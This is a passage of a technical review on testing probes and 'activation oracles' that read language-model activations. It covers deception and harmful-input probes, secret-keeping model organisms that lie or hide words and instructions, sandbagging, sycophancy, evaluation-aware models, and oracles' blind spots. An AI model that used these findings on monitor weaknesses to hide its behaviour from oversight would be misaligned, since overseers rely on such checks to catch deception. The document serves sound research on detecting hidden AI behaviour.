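Garg applied this to probes by Chen and colleagues (2024) that predict a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2's activations. The probes' accuracies were 0.94 to 0.98, but the floor was 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays meant to reveal these attributes, so the test couldn't show whether the model represents them.

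### Why a shortcut survives an in-distribution test

Suppose a feature such as length agrees with the label on a share $r$ of the examples in one source. A probe that detects only this feature will have an accuracy of about $r$ on new examples from that source, and about $r'$ on another source where the agreement is $r'$. With $r = 0.95$ and $r' = 0.5$, its accuracy drops from 95% to chance. If the feature disagrees with the label more often than it agrees in the new source, the probe does worse than chance. Removing duplicates doesn't help, because the probe hasn't memorised any examples. A control task with random labels wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it measures memorisation.

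Shortcuts often come from how researchers build a dataset. When all the harmful prompts come from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, any difference in format between the collections predicts the label. In an early version of the professor's hint task, the hint was sometimes wrong, and monitors reached an AUC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the model had answered correctly. Ivanova and colleagues then made every hint correct.

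The sycophancy task still contained a shortcut. A model that is unsure of its answer is easier to sway, and a baseline that used only the model's uncertainty during its reasoning had an AUC of 0.83 out of distribution, competitive with the best methods. Changing the dataset didn't expose this shortcut because it was present in both sources.

Prompted monitors can also detect the wrong feature. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts and probes fitted without labels from the task. On a set of political claims, most methods tracked each claim's political leaning instead of its truth, although the prompt clearly asked about truth.

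Truth probes can rely on shortcuts that a new dataset removes. Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on sets of simple statements, including comparisons such as "x is larger than y". Garg found that word and letter counts alone predict the truth of these comparisons with 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy. For instance, a statement that ninety-five is larger than another two-digit number is nearly always true. A probe's high score within such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that it detects truth.

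When the test uses Spanish–English translations, however, a word-count classifier trained on the number comparisons scores 0.49, while the published probes, trained on the same comparisons, reach 0.97. That gives $U$ = 0.48 / 0.51, or 0.94. This is one of the strongest positive results for a probe, because the words in its training data don't help on the test.

### Harmful-input probes on new datasets

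Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, report one of the most dramatic failures. They trained classifiers on last-layer activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the harmless data. They then tested the frozen classifiers on three unseen datasets. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Harmful training data | In-distribution test | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
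|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |

Each of the unseen datasets has only one class, so accuracy on HarmBench is a true positive rate and accuracy on Dolly is a true negative rate. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.25 for the first classifier, which is the testbed's chance level, and 0.07 for the second. Larger models did no better. On Gemma 3 27B, the classifier trained on ForbiddenQuestions missed every harmful prompt in HarmBench.

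Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the datasets that the harmful prompts came from flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. The paper reports these false alarms as a fall in accuracy to between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, the classifiers correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, so they had relied heavily on phrasing. If the training data included the harmful originals, some of the errors could also have occurred because the test prompts were near-copies of training prompts with the opposite label.

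Other probes have transferred much better. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested probes on 13 benchmarks of jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary chat. David and Fomin, who work for the security company Zenity, held out each benchmark in turn and trained on the other 12. In their analysis of transfer between sources, AUC was 0.93 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.96 on Qwen3.5-9B and 0.74 on Gemma 4 12B. Gemma's AUC rose to 0.93 when they inserted an instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the input, and probed the activation at the end of that instruction.

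Both papers report results on HarmBench. David and Fomin's probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.81 on it without the extra instruction, whereas Wang and colleagues' classifiers caught 29% or 7.5% of its prompts. These results are compatible for two reasons. David and Fomin trained on many sources, which made the quirks of any one collection less useful to the probe. AUC also doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe can rank most harmful prompts above most harmless ones and still miss them because its threshold was set on another dataset.

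The better result doesn't prove that the probe detects harmfulness, and David and Fomin don't claim that it does. Attack benchmarks may share a style that ordinary chat lacks, and leaving one benchmark out doesn't remove that style from the others. David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin in which classifiers lost 8 to 16 points of AUC on datasets left out of training.

### A bad probe or a different concept

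A probe that fails on new data may still rank examples reasonably well. On the follow-up task, Ivanova and colleagues' attention probe scored near zero out of distribution but had an AUC of 0.6, so it still picked up some signal even though its threshold no longer worked. Something similar may have happened with answer entropy, where the attention probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.42 to a median of −0.88 across four new datasets. The average entropy was 0.03 in one of them and 0.45 in another. A probe that learned one dataset's scale can put examples in roughly the right order and still predict every value badly.

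The new data may also contain less information, which can lower a probe's score even when neither the probe nor the representation has failed. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task simple enough that the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the data changed, a probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the range between the floor and the ceiling before the change and 82% after it.

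If neither explanation fits, the researcher can train a second probe on labelled examples from the new source and test it on other examples from that source. If the second probe succeeds, the activations contain a usable signal that the original probe missed. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) did this with probes trained on role-played deception and tested on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It kept only the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most. New probes restricted to those directions could separate honest from deceptive responses on every target dataset, so the original data already contained directions that would have worked.

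More varied training data sometimes fixes a probe that fails on new kinds of text. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes on Gemma 3 failed when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on several styles had an average AUC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles left out of training. The labels meant the same thing across styles, but the original training data was too narrow.

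A new dataset can also apply the same label to something different. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests deception probes on several kinds of lie. In one, the model follows an instruction to convince the user of something that contradicts its established belief about itself, such as that it is human. In another, researchers have fine-tuned the model to keep the user's gender secret, and it lies by denying that it knows. A probe trained on false statements about geography could miss that denial and still detect factual errors well, so the miss counts as a failure only if the probe's makers claimed that it detects deception.

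The harder dispute is whether language models themselves have one concept of truth or several. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes transferred poorly between tasks and that most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. It concludes that models represent truth differently in each task, but low similarity alone doesn't show this. When activations have thousands of dimensions, many different directions can separate the same training set, so two probes can point in different directions even if the model has a single representation of truth. A cosine similarity of 0.5 is also an angle of 60 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of orthogonal.

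*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on their own type of data. Probes trained on any of five types of truth transferred well to the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies and "expectation-inverted" lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth. Reversing its answers would give about 0.72, so it relied on a feature that goes with truth in one setting and with falsehood in the other.

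A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, which the paper takes as evidence of a general truth direction. Such a direction exists in the sense that one set of weights works on every type. But if the model had a separate direction for each type, and each varied only on its own type, a probe could add them up and also work on every type. Training on all types but one and testing on the one left out would be more informative, because the probe would have no examples from which to learn that type's own direction.

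## Testing an oracle on tasks it was not trained on

Unlike a probe, an oracle accepts any question, and researchers want it mainly for questions that have no labelled examples. A test of whether it can answer such questions has to keep whole tasks out of its training, and often the target model as well.

### What each test held out

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on system-prompt questions, seven classification datasets and context prediction, then tested them on four other kinds of material.

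Seven more classification datasets cover a sentence's language, a news story's topic, whether a sentence has a singular or plural subject, whether a headline concerns Donald Trump, Barack Obama or China, and whether a historical figure is male. The oracle gets a single activation from near the end of each text.

The secret-keeping models come from Cywiński and colleagues (2025). Twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B play Taboo, a game in which each copy gives hints about its secret word without saying it. Other copies answer as though they know the user's gender, but deny knowing it. A version of Llama 3.3 70B receives an instruction in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, and follows the instruction without revealing it. Karvonen and colleagues ran each model on a request for its secret, such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", and gave the oracle the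 activations.

Another six models, based on Qwen3-8B and Gemma, had been fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or encourage risk-taking in extreme sports. The researchers ran the original and the fine-tuned model on a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted one set of activations from the other over the first ten tokens, and asked the oracle to describe the difference. An agent based on GPT-5 used ten such descriptions to guess what the model had been fine-tuned to do, and another model graded the guess from 1 to 5.

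The last test used the researchers' own version of the shuffled PersonaQA facts, covering 100 fictional people. The prompt gave only the person's name, as in Li and colleagues' test.

| Test | New to the oracle | Familiar from training | Oracle's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Datasets and most questions | Yes/no format, target model | Above the untrained copy | Untrained copy: near chance |
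| Taboo | Fine-tuned models, their secret words | Original model | 21% | Best interpretability baseline: 4% |
| User gender | Fine-tuned models | Original model, questions about gender | 97% | Guessing: 50% |
| Side constraint | Fine-tuned model, hidden instructions | Original model | 59% | Best interpretability baseline: 52% |
| Misaligned models | Fine-tuned models, activation differences | Original models | About 2 out of 5 | Tuned interpretability method: about 2 out of 5 |
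| Personas (open models) | Fine-tuned models, facts about people | Original models | About 14% | Untrained copy: about 5% |

Less is held out in the classification tests than in the others. Karvonen and colleagues expected their full oracle to beat one trained only on the LatentQA data, because that data contains no classification tasks. The comparison shows that training on yes/no questions helps on other yes/no questions, but it is weak evidence that the oracle can handle an unfamiliar kind of task.

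The gender secret also overlaps with training, since one of the training datasets has questions on whether a text is about a man. But an oracle trained only on LatentQA reached 91% at its best learning rate, so most of the 97% can't be due to the overlap.

### How strong the results are

The baselines for the secret-keeping models are the published results of Cywiński and colleagues, who tuned a pipeline of one to four steps by hand for each task. Karvonen and colleagues asked the oracle a single question. This is simpler in practice, which is an advantage, but the oracle had been trained on a million examples.

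On one of the three tasks, the oracle did worse than the best method that used no activations. That method starts a new user turn with words such as "The secret is" and lets the model finish the sentence. An auditor who only wants the secret should also try prompting.

The gap on Taboo is large, but the test has only 20 secret words. If the oracle always succeeded on some words and always failed on others, a score of 21% would have a standard error of about 9 points. Running more prompts on the same 20 models wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

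The score also depends on which activations the oracle receives. The LatentQA-only oracle found 4.4% of the Taboo words when it got the activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when it got only the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn. This 17-point difference is about as large as the gap between the full oracle and the best interpretability baseline. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an auditor without known answers would find it hard to search for the best position. They recommend using the whole sequence by default, which did better on most of their other tests.

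They wrote two questions by hand for each setting and used validation prompts to choose the better one. The validation prompts word the request to the target model differently from the test prompts, but the model's secret is the same in both. With only two candidates, the choice can't have inflated the scores much. They also compared six learning rates on four of the evaluation benchmarks and chose one. The full oracle scored about the same at every rate except the highest, so this choice probably made little difference either. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they chose the rate using tests separate from the evaluation benchmarks.

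The side constraint isn't hidden as deeply as the other secrets, because the encoded instruction appears in the prompt. An oracle that recovered the encoded string from the activations could decode it itself, without using anything the target model had worked out. GPT-4.1 extracted a short phrase from the oracle's conversational answers before scoring, so the 59% measures the oracle and GPT-4.1 together.

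For the misaligned models, a grade of 2 means that the agent roughly identified the topic of the fine-tuning but didn't notice that the advice was bad. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this is close to the maximum, since five of the six models behaved well outside their narrow topic. But higher grades look possible, because the agent could question the models about that topic, and identifying it while hinting that something is wrong earns a 3. The oracle tied with the baseline but took less effort, since it used one fixed, untuned question while the baseline needed about 100 trial runs to tune its settings.

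The rise from 5% to 14% on personas is modest. Many attribute values belong to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving the same answer would usually score 3% to 5%, or more if one sport or food were common. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but its score was about the same whatever data the oracle had trained on, so that result is little evidence about the training recipe.

An experiment that kept the amount of data fixed gives better evidence for the recipe. One oracle for Qwen3-8B was trained on 400,000 system-prompt and classification examples, and another on the same number of examples, 60% of which were context prediction. The second oracle did better on most of the tests, even though it was trained on far fewer questions. Since context prediction doesn't resemble the questions in any of the tests, familiarity with their format can't explain the gain.

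### Training on the altered model

Every test in the table except classification holds out the target model, because the oracle was trained only on the original model. Two studies from 2026 found that holding out the altered model makes the task easier for the oracle, although holding something out usually makes a test harder.

Some unwanted behaviours appear during pre-training or develop gradually, so an auditor may have no clean original model and have to train the oracle on the suspect model itself. In both studies, an oracle trained this way reported the hidden fact less often, although it might be expected to report it too readily because the fact is already in its weights when training starts.

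Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained seven versions of OLMo 2 1B to prefer Italian food and seven to fixate on military submarines. Within each group, they used different training methods to produce the behaviour equally often. They built one oracle from an Italian-food model, one from a submarine model and one from a model with neither behaviour. They gave each oracle activations from ordinary prompts, then used a language model to guess the behaviour from the oracles' answers.

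In both families, the oracle built from a model with the behaviour detected it less often than the other two. The submarine oracle detected the preference for Italian food about as well as the clean oracle, so training on an altered model hadn't damaged its general ability. The pattern was the same when the oracles received activation differences. Fornasiere and colleagues plot these results without giving exact figures. They repeated the test on the Taboo models from Karvonen and colleagues' evaluation, and again each oracle built from a Taboo model did worse on that model than the clean oracle did.

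*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports results from a similar experiment on Qwen3-8B, using models fine-tuned to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some models gave helpful clues, while others refused to discuss the secret. The table shows results for the models that gave clues and were trained only on Taboo conversations.

| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word recovered | Exact word or close associate |
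|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The paper describes these scores as averages over several types of prompt, some unrelated to the secret. But it also gives 93% as the original-model oracle's score on the easiest type alone, averaged over models trained with and without ordinary chat data. The average over all types is unlikely to be higher than that, so the 94% may cover only the easier prompts. The ranking of the three oracles is more reliable than the exact figures. For models trained to refuse, every oracle did worse and the gaps between them were smaller.

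A model that hides both "leaf" and "moon" allows a more direct comparison, because the oracles all receive the same activations. On requests for a hint, the oracle trained on the original model gave "leaf" a probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. An oracle trained on a leaf-hiding model gave them 0.011 and 0.239, and one trained on a moon-hiding model gave them 0.069 and 0.143. Each of the latter two oracles gave the word hidden by the model it was trained on less than half the probability that the first oracle did.

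### Why the blind spot appears

Fornasiere and colleagues offer an informal explanation. Suppose that an activation from the original model on prompt $x$ is roughly

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

where $\mu$ is the model's average activation and $\delta(x)$ is what this prompt adds. The answers in the oracle's training data depend only on $\delta(x)$, so the oracle learns to ignore $\mu$. In a model with a preference for Italian food, the activation also has a component $q(x)$ that represents the preference:

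$$h(x) = \mu + q(x) + \delta(x)$$

If $q(x)$ is present throughout training and no correct answer mentions Italian food, the oracle learns to ignore $q(x)$ too. An oracle trained on the original model does not learn to ignore it, so $q(x)$ stands out when it appears in a fine-tuned copy.

Another explanation is that the oracle inherits the target model's tendency to conceal a secret. This might contribute in the Taboo experiments, where an oracle built from one secret-keeping model also tended to do worse on the others. But a preference for Italian food isn't a secret, and the oracle built from a model with that preference had the same blind spot. The first explanation fits both cases.

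The oracle's confidence does not reveal the problem. In one comparison on the leaf-hiding model, the oracle trained on such a model gave its top answer a probability of 0.86 and "leaf" a probability of 0.28. The original-model oracle gave its top answer 0.80 and "leaf" 0.63.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* argues that the secret word is still present inside the failing oracle, because a linear probe on the oracle's activations can identify it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probe's training and test folds contained activations from the same fine-tuned models. The probe could have learned to recognise each model instead of its secret word. The paper acknowledges this problem for its probes on the target models, and it also tested those probes on models that were left out of training but hid the same words. The probes transferred well. The paper doesn't report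 a similar test for the probes inside the oracles.

A separate experiment supports the claim without using a probe. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from six middle layers raised the probability of the hidden word by a factor of 1.5 to 3, depending on the word. The oracle must therefore have had some usable information about the word before this change.

These are extreme cases, since every target model fully expressed the behaviour before oracle training began. Nobody has tested an oracle trained on an early version of a model in which the behaviour was only starting to develop. Until someone does, the scores of Karvonen and colleagues support claims only about behaviour that was absent from the version the oracle trained on and was added later by fine-tuning.

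### AObench

Karvonen and colleagues' tests mostly concern facts and behaviour added by fine-tuning. In June 2026, Bauer and colleagues released AObench, a collection of tests that also covers a model's reasoning on ordinary problems. Its 11 tasks are:

- identifying a Taboo word, a persona, the numbers in a sum and the subject of a problem
- predicting the answer the model would give to a multiple-choice question if someone interrupted its reasoning
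- predicting whether the model is about to revise its reasoning
- detecting sycophancy, and noticing that a question lacks a necessary piece of information
- describing the model's reasoning specifically, and without inventing details
- giving different answers when the same tokens appear after different earlier text.

Bauer and colleagues adjust each score for chance and average the results. The original recipe scored 0.244. Replacing LatentQA with their questions about chains of thought raised the score to 0.310. When they also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, trained context prediction on text that the target model wrote, and added the activations at twice the strength, it rose to 0.435. They trained every version on 50 million tokens, so the amount of data doesn't explain the rise.

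Bauer and colleagues ran all the versions on the same tests, so the comparison between recipes is fair. It is less clear how much of the rise would carry over to other questions. Both the new training data and many AObench tasks consist of questions about a model's reasoning, so the new oracle may have had more relevant training. Bauer and colleagues also used AObench to compare their changes, which makes it partly a validation set. However, most of the individual tasks improved, and no single one accounts for the rise. They describe the gain in capability as marginal, but the answers as substantially more specific and usable.

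They also trained the oracle on the narrow tasks from Ivanova and colleagues' testbed. It consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. They don't give the scores, so this is an informal report more than a measured result. It is still informative because the oracle, like a probe, had training examples for each task. If a model with billions of parameters can't beat a linear probe with the same kind of training, perhaps the usable information in those activations is mostly linear. Or both readers may have lacked varied enough training data. Either way, a researcher with labels and one fixed question has little reason to train an oracle.

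Once an oracle has trained on a testbed task, that task is no longer held out, even if the test examples come from a new dataset. Its score is then comparable to a probe's, not to that of an oracle that has never trained on the task.

### Accuracy of 0.50 and AUC of 0.83

AObench was also intended as a response to the March 2026 study *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, which found that oracles performed poorly on sycophancy and other safety tasks. Bauer and colleagues attribute the near-chance results largely to the oracles' tendency to answer "No", which lowers accuracy but not AUC. The accuracy of 0.50 and AUC of 0.83 mentioned earlier come from their sycophancy task.

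This is a good reason not to judge an oracle by accuracy alone. But it doesn't explain the earlier sycophancy result, because that study also reported AUC, which was at most 0.60.

Chance is also unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the oracle's true AUC were 0.83, an estimate from even 20 examples would have a standard error of about 0.095, so 0.60 is more than two standard errors below that. The difference more likely arose because the two studies tested different things. The earlier study used Qwen3-32B and prompts where a hint about the user's preference reliably changed the answer. AObench uses Scruples, a collection of everyday moral dilemmas.

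The oracle may have reached an AUC of 0.83 by detecting only uncertainty, not sycophancy. In Ivanova and colleagues' sycophancy task, which also involves moral judgements, the uncertainty baseline reached the same score on new data. Running that baseline on AObench's examples would help settle whether the oracle detected more than uncertainty.

Setting a better threshold usually requires labelled examples. An auditor with one suspect model and one question may have none, and will only get the answer "No". If a paper reports both accuracy and AUC, that auditor can see how much the oracle's measured performance depends on the threshold.

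The reply also covers only yes/no questions. The earlier study's complaints about vague answers and invented details don't concern thresholds, and Bauer and colleagues accept them as real problems. One partial remedy is to ask the oracle the same question several times and keep only answers that mostly agree. On Taboo, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only items where at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy was 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained. This filter might not catch the blind spot in oracles trained on an altered model, since those oracles can be confidently wrong.

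### Whether model organisms are too easy

Most of this evidence comes from model organisms, which critics say are unusually easy to read. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can shift a model's activations in the same direction on almost any prompt. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues (2025) that found traces of this shift in activation differences, often strongest in the first few tokens. This would explain how an oracle can detect that a model was fine-tuned to give risky financial advice from its activations on a request for a joke. A behaviour that developed over months of varied training may leave no such trace.

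The usual precaution is to mix ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data. These conversations made up 90% of the data for the Taboo and gender models, and half for the misaligned models. Karvonen and colleagues still describe their benchmarks as simplified and narrow, and say oracles need testing on models with more realistic training.

How easy an organism is to read also depends on the prompt. None of Fornasiere and colleagues' oracles could recover a Taboo word on prompts unrelated to the game. But when the target model gives a hint, the activations come from text that contains a clue. If the model has just written about something green that grows on trees, an oracle that reconstructs the text can guess "leaf" as a person would. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* includes a condition that prevents this, in which every model produces the same neutral reply, such as "I understand."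 A high score on hints alone is much weaker evidence that the oracle found something hidden.

One recent model organism provided a difficult test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its response whenever the model recognises that someone is testing it, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign labels each prompt. An oracle trained on the original model then had to predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear.

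The researchers tried 18 ways of scoring the oracle, which differed in question format, answer order and layer. The best had a median AUC of 0.632 over four benchmarks. They chose it using those same benchmarks, so 0.632 is probably too high. When they switched off the oracle's training and again picked the best of the 18, the median was 0.580, so the training had added little.

The comparison looks even worse for the oracle if the untrained model's answers can be reversed. With the oracle's best scoring method, the untrained model's median AUC was 0.362, which would become 0.638 if its two answers were swapped. Knowing to swap them requires labels, but the researchers also used labels to choose the scoring method. One of the four benchmarks also has a shortcut, because the first word of the prompt predicts the sign almost perfectly. On the other three, the oracle's median AUC was 0.562.

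This result doesn't prove that oracles fail on realistic models. The activations may contain little about the sign at that point, since the best of the other methods, which measures how strongly an activation favours words about evaluation, reached only 0.717. The result does show that model organisms vary widely in difficulty, so a researcher has to measure the difficulty of each one. One way is to run a simple method on the same organism. If an untrained copy of the target model can also find the secret, success by a trained oracle means little. Fine-tuning several versions of the organism with different amounts of ordinary conversation would show whether the oracle still succeeds as the trace gets fainter.

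### A procedure for testing an oracle

1. List everything the oracle trained on. This includes the source of every text, the question templates, the model that wrote the questions, and the exact version of the target model that supplied the activations. Include the data behind the oracle's starting weights too.

2. For each test, write down which unit is new: the wording, the fact, the dataset, the task or the target model. Then look for the nearest training example. For a fine-tuned target, state whether the oracle trained on the version before or after the change. If users won't have a clean earlier version, build a second oracle from the altered model and report its score as well.

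3. Give the baselines comparable access to training data. An untrained copy of the target model, with the same activations and question, shows what the oracle's training added. An oracle trained without the most similar task shows how much that practice helped. A probe trained on labelled examples of the test task has an advantage over an oracle that had none, so its held-out score is best treated as an estimate of what the activations contain. If the oracle also trained on the task, the two can compete directly on the same labels.

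4. Fix the question, the layer and the token positions before scoring. Choose them on validation material that holds out the same unit as the test, so that a test on new secret words uses other secret words for validation. Give each baseline the same number of attempts. The number of tokens matters as much as the wording. On AObench's task about revising a line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with fifty, which moved it from below a text-only baseline to above it.

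5. Run the frozen setup once. For yes/no questions, report accuracy at the threshold chosen on validation data, along with AUC. For open questions, decide in advance what counts as correct, and check a sample of the grading by hand, because Bauer and colleagues found language-model judges noisy. Calculate the standard error from the number of held-out units, not the number of prompts.

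## Checking that the answer came from the activations

A reader can pass a clean held-out test by using text inversion or its own knowledge, without extracting anything the target model worked out. Researchers also need controls that repeat the test with one source of information removed or replaced.

| Control | What the researcher changes | What to suspect if the scores or answers stay the same |
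|---|---|---|
| No activations | Removes the activations and asks the same question | The question or general knowledge gives the answer away |
| Text only | Gives a language model the input text in place of the activations | The text is enough to answer |
| Swapped activations | Supplies activations from another input | The reader follows cues in the question |
| Same tokens | Keeps the words at the chosen positions but changes what came before | The reader only recovers those words |
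| Same text, different model | Keeps the whole input but changes the target model | The reader reports the text or its own knowledge |

### Removing the activations

The no-activation baseline is the easiest control to run. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* applied it to topics censored in China. Qwen3 models have learned facts about these topics but give false answers or refuse to discuss them, so an oracle might be able to detect the withheld facts. The paper used prompts about the persecution of Falun Gong, Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the detention camps for Uyghurs, and scored each topic out of three.

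The oracle detected censorship in 5 of 9 cases with activations and in 7 of 9 without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that received the conversation as text also detected it in 5. Nine cases are too few to show that the activations made the oracle worse, but there is no sign that they helped. The oracle began as a copy of Qwen, so it already had the censored facts in its weights. Some questions also name the subject, such as one that asks whether the model is hiding information about organ harvesting. The researchers suspect that oracle training had loosened Qwen's censorship too, since the oracle revealed censored facts more readily without activations.

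A low score on this baseline can be misleading. An oracle always has activations during training, so empty placeholders are unfamiliar input and may lead it to answer badly even when it doesn't need activations to answer correctly. One alternative is to supply the average activation over the whole dataset, which is more like the training input but contains nothing specific to the item. Another is to train a second reader without activations.

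### Giving a language model the text

Li and colleagues ran the text-only control on six sets of factual questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate readers. Each item has a text that mentions a subject, such as the United States, and a question about that subject, such as what its currency is. The LatentQA-trained reader received the question and the target model's activations, while the text-only model received the question and the text. Both were copies of the target model.

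With Llama 3, the reader and the text-only model both had an average accuracy of 0.64. With Ministral, the text-only model averaged 0.68 and the reader averaged 0.61.

The averages give each task equal weight, which hides a difference between tasks. On Llama 3, the reader did significantly better than the text-only model on the two largest tasks, naming an athlete's position (0.66 to 0.59) and sport (0.84 to 0.76). Weighting each task by its number of examples gives the reader 0.71 and the text-only model 0.66. On Ministral, the text-only model is still ahead with this weighting, 0.69 to 0.66. The reader's lead on Llama 3 may not come from the activations, though. An answer counted as correct only if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens, and the text-only model tended to be wordier because it wasn't trained to give short answers.

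A tie also doesn't prove that the reader used only the text. The text-only model is a copy of the target, so when it processes a sentence about the United States, it computes the same activations that the reader receives. If those activations represent "dollar", both models can use them. The tie shows that the benchmark can't distinguish a reader that extracts the target's knowledge from one that recovers the text. Li and colleagues conclude that such datasets are poorly suited to evaluating readers.

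Bauer and colleagues tried a stricter version early in their project. They trained a model on the same objective as the oracle, but gave it all the text up to the relevant point instead of activations. This model performed about as well as the oracle. They mention this only in a footnote and say they are too uncertain about the result to present it as strong evidence.

If the result holds, it casts doubt on the original oracle's lead over a text-only baseline on AObench's task about revising a line of reasoning. The baseline was an ordinary Qwen3-8B that was given the full text but had no training on questions of this kind, so the oracle's lead could come from that training.

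A text-only baseline also needs the earlier input, because an activation can contain traces of any of it. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the oracle scored 66% on multiple-choice questions about why Qwen3-32B had changed course in its reasoning, and a language model scored 47%. There were only 15 questions, so the difference was three answers. The language model also received only the tokens at the chosen positions, typically a full stop and "Wait", so the oracle could have scored higher by recovering the words before them. The oracle was also better at producing the preceding tokens, with an F1 score of 0.45 against about 0.20, but that task is text inversion by definition.

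The same researchers also took 2,300 points in the model's reasoning where it was about to change course, and asked the oracle open questions about why. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason about 230 times. They then removed every case that a language model could answer from the preceding text, which left about 100. These are the best candidates for answers that came from the model's activations. But they make up only about 4% of the 2,300 points, so a small rate of grading errors could account for many of them. A stronger language model might also have answered some of them from the text.

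In a separate comparison on 181 cases, a language model got none right when given only the tokens at the chosen positions, and 51 right when also given the user's prompt. The researchers report that the oracle beat both baselines. They don't explain how they chose the 181 cases, and if they chose ones the oracle had already got right, neither baseline could have scored higher.

### Rebuilding the text from the activations

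The text-only control shows that the text is enough to answer a question. It doesn't show that a reader could get the text, since the reader receives only activations. Li and colleagues tested this on the same six tasks:

1. They trained a copy of Llama 3 as an inverter, using 8.8 million passages of web text. It received the target model's layer 15 activations for a whole passage and learned to output the passage word for word.
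2. They ran the target model on the test texts, which the inverter had not trained on, and had the inverter reconstruct each text from its activations.
3. They gave the reconstruction and the question to a language model that received no activations. They tried an ordinary Llama 3 and one trained on LatentQA with text as its input.
4. They scored the answers by the same rule as the reader's.

The reconstructions were nearly perfect. Their BLEU score, which measures overlap in short runs of words, was 95 out of 100. These are the accuracies on the six tasks:

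| What answered the question | Currency | Food and country | Athlete's position | Athlete's sport | Product's company | Star's constellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, average of layers 1–15 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Reader, layer 15 only | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary Llama 3, reconstructed text | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
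| LatentQA-trained Llama 3, reconstructed text | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

In Li and colleagues' table, the layer 15 reader beats inversion on both athlete tasks, so the table doesn't support their claim that inversion always wins when both use a single layer. On the other four tasks, the ordinary Llama did as well as the reader or better.

The experiment shows that text inversion could produce most of the reader's score, but not that the reader works this way, since the inverter is a separate model with its own training. Anyone who wants to use these six tasks as evidence that a reader extracts the target's knowledge would still need to show that the reader isn't just inverting text.

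Inversion is harder with fewer activations. From a single activation, the best inverter had a BLEU score of 13. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the structure but gets the name wrong. An ordinary Llama working from these poor reconstructions still named the right currency 44% of the time, so restricting a reader to one activation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

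*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) builds the separation into the reader. Its inverter reconstructs a text from one activation without receiving a question, and a second model answers questions from that text alone. An auditor can compare the reconstruction with the real input to identify which errors came from the inverter. However, anything the target model inferred is lost unless the inverter writes it into the text.

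### Swapping the activations

In a swap test, the researcher keeps the question and replaces the activations with those from another input. A reader that uses the activations should then give the correct answer for the new input, while one that follows cues in the question will give the same answer as before.

A swap would expose the oracle in the earlier example that always answered "Yes" to questions about London. Suppose a researcher takes 200 questions that name the city in the text and asks each of them twice, first with that text's activations and then with activations from a text about a different city. The right answer is "Yes" the first time and "No" the second. With invented figures, three oracles might do as follows:

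| Oracle | "Yes" with the matching text | "Yes" with the swapped text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the activations | 90% | 8% | 82 points |
| Follows the question | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Does some of each | 90% | 55% | 35 points |

The three look identical before the swap. The difference between the columns is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Cues in the question can't raise this difference because every question appears once with each answer.

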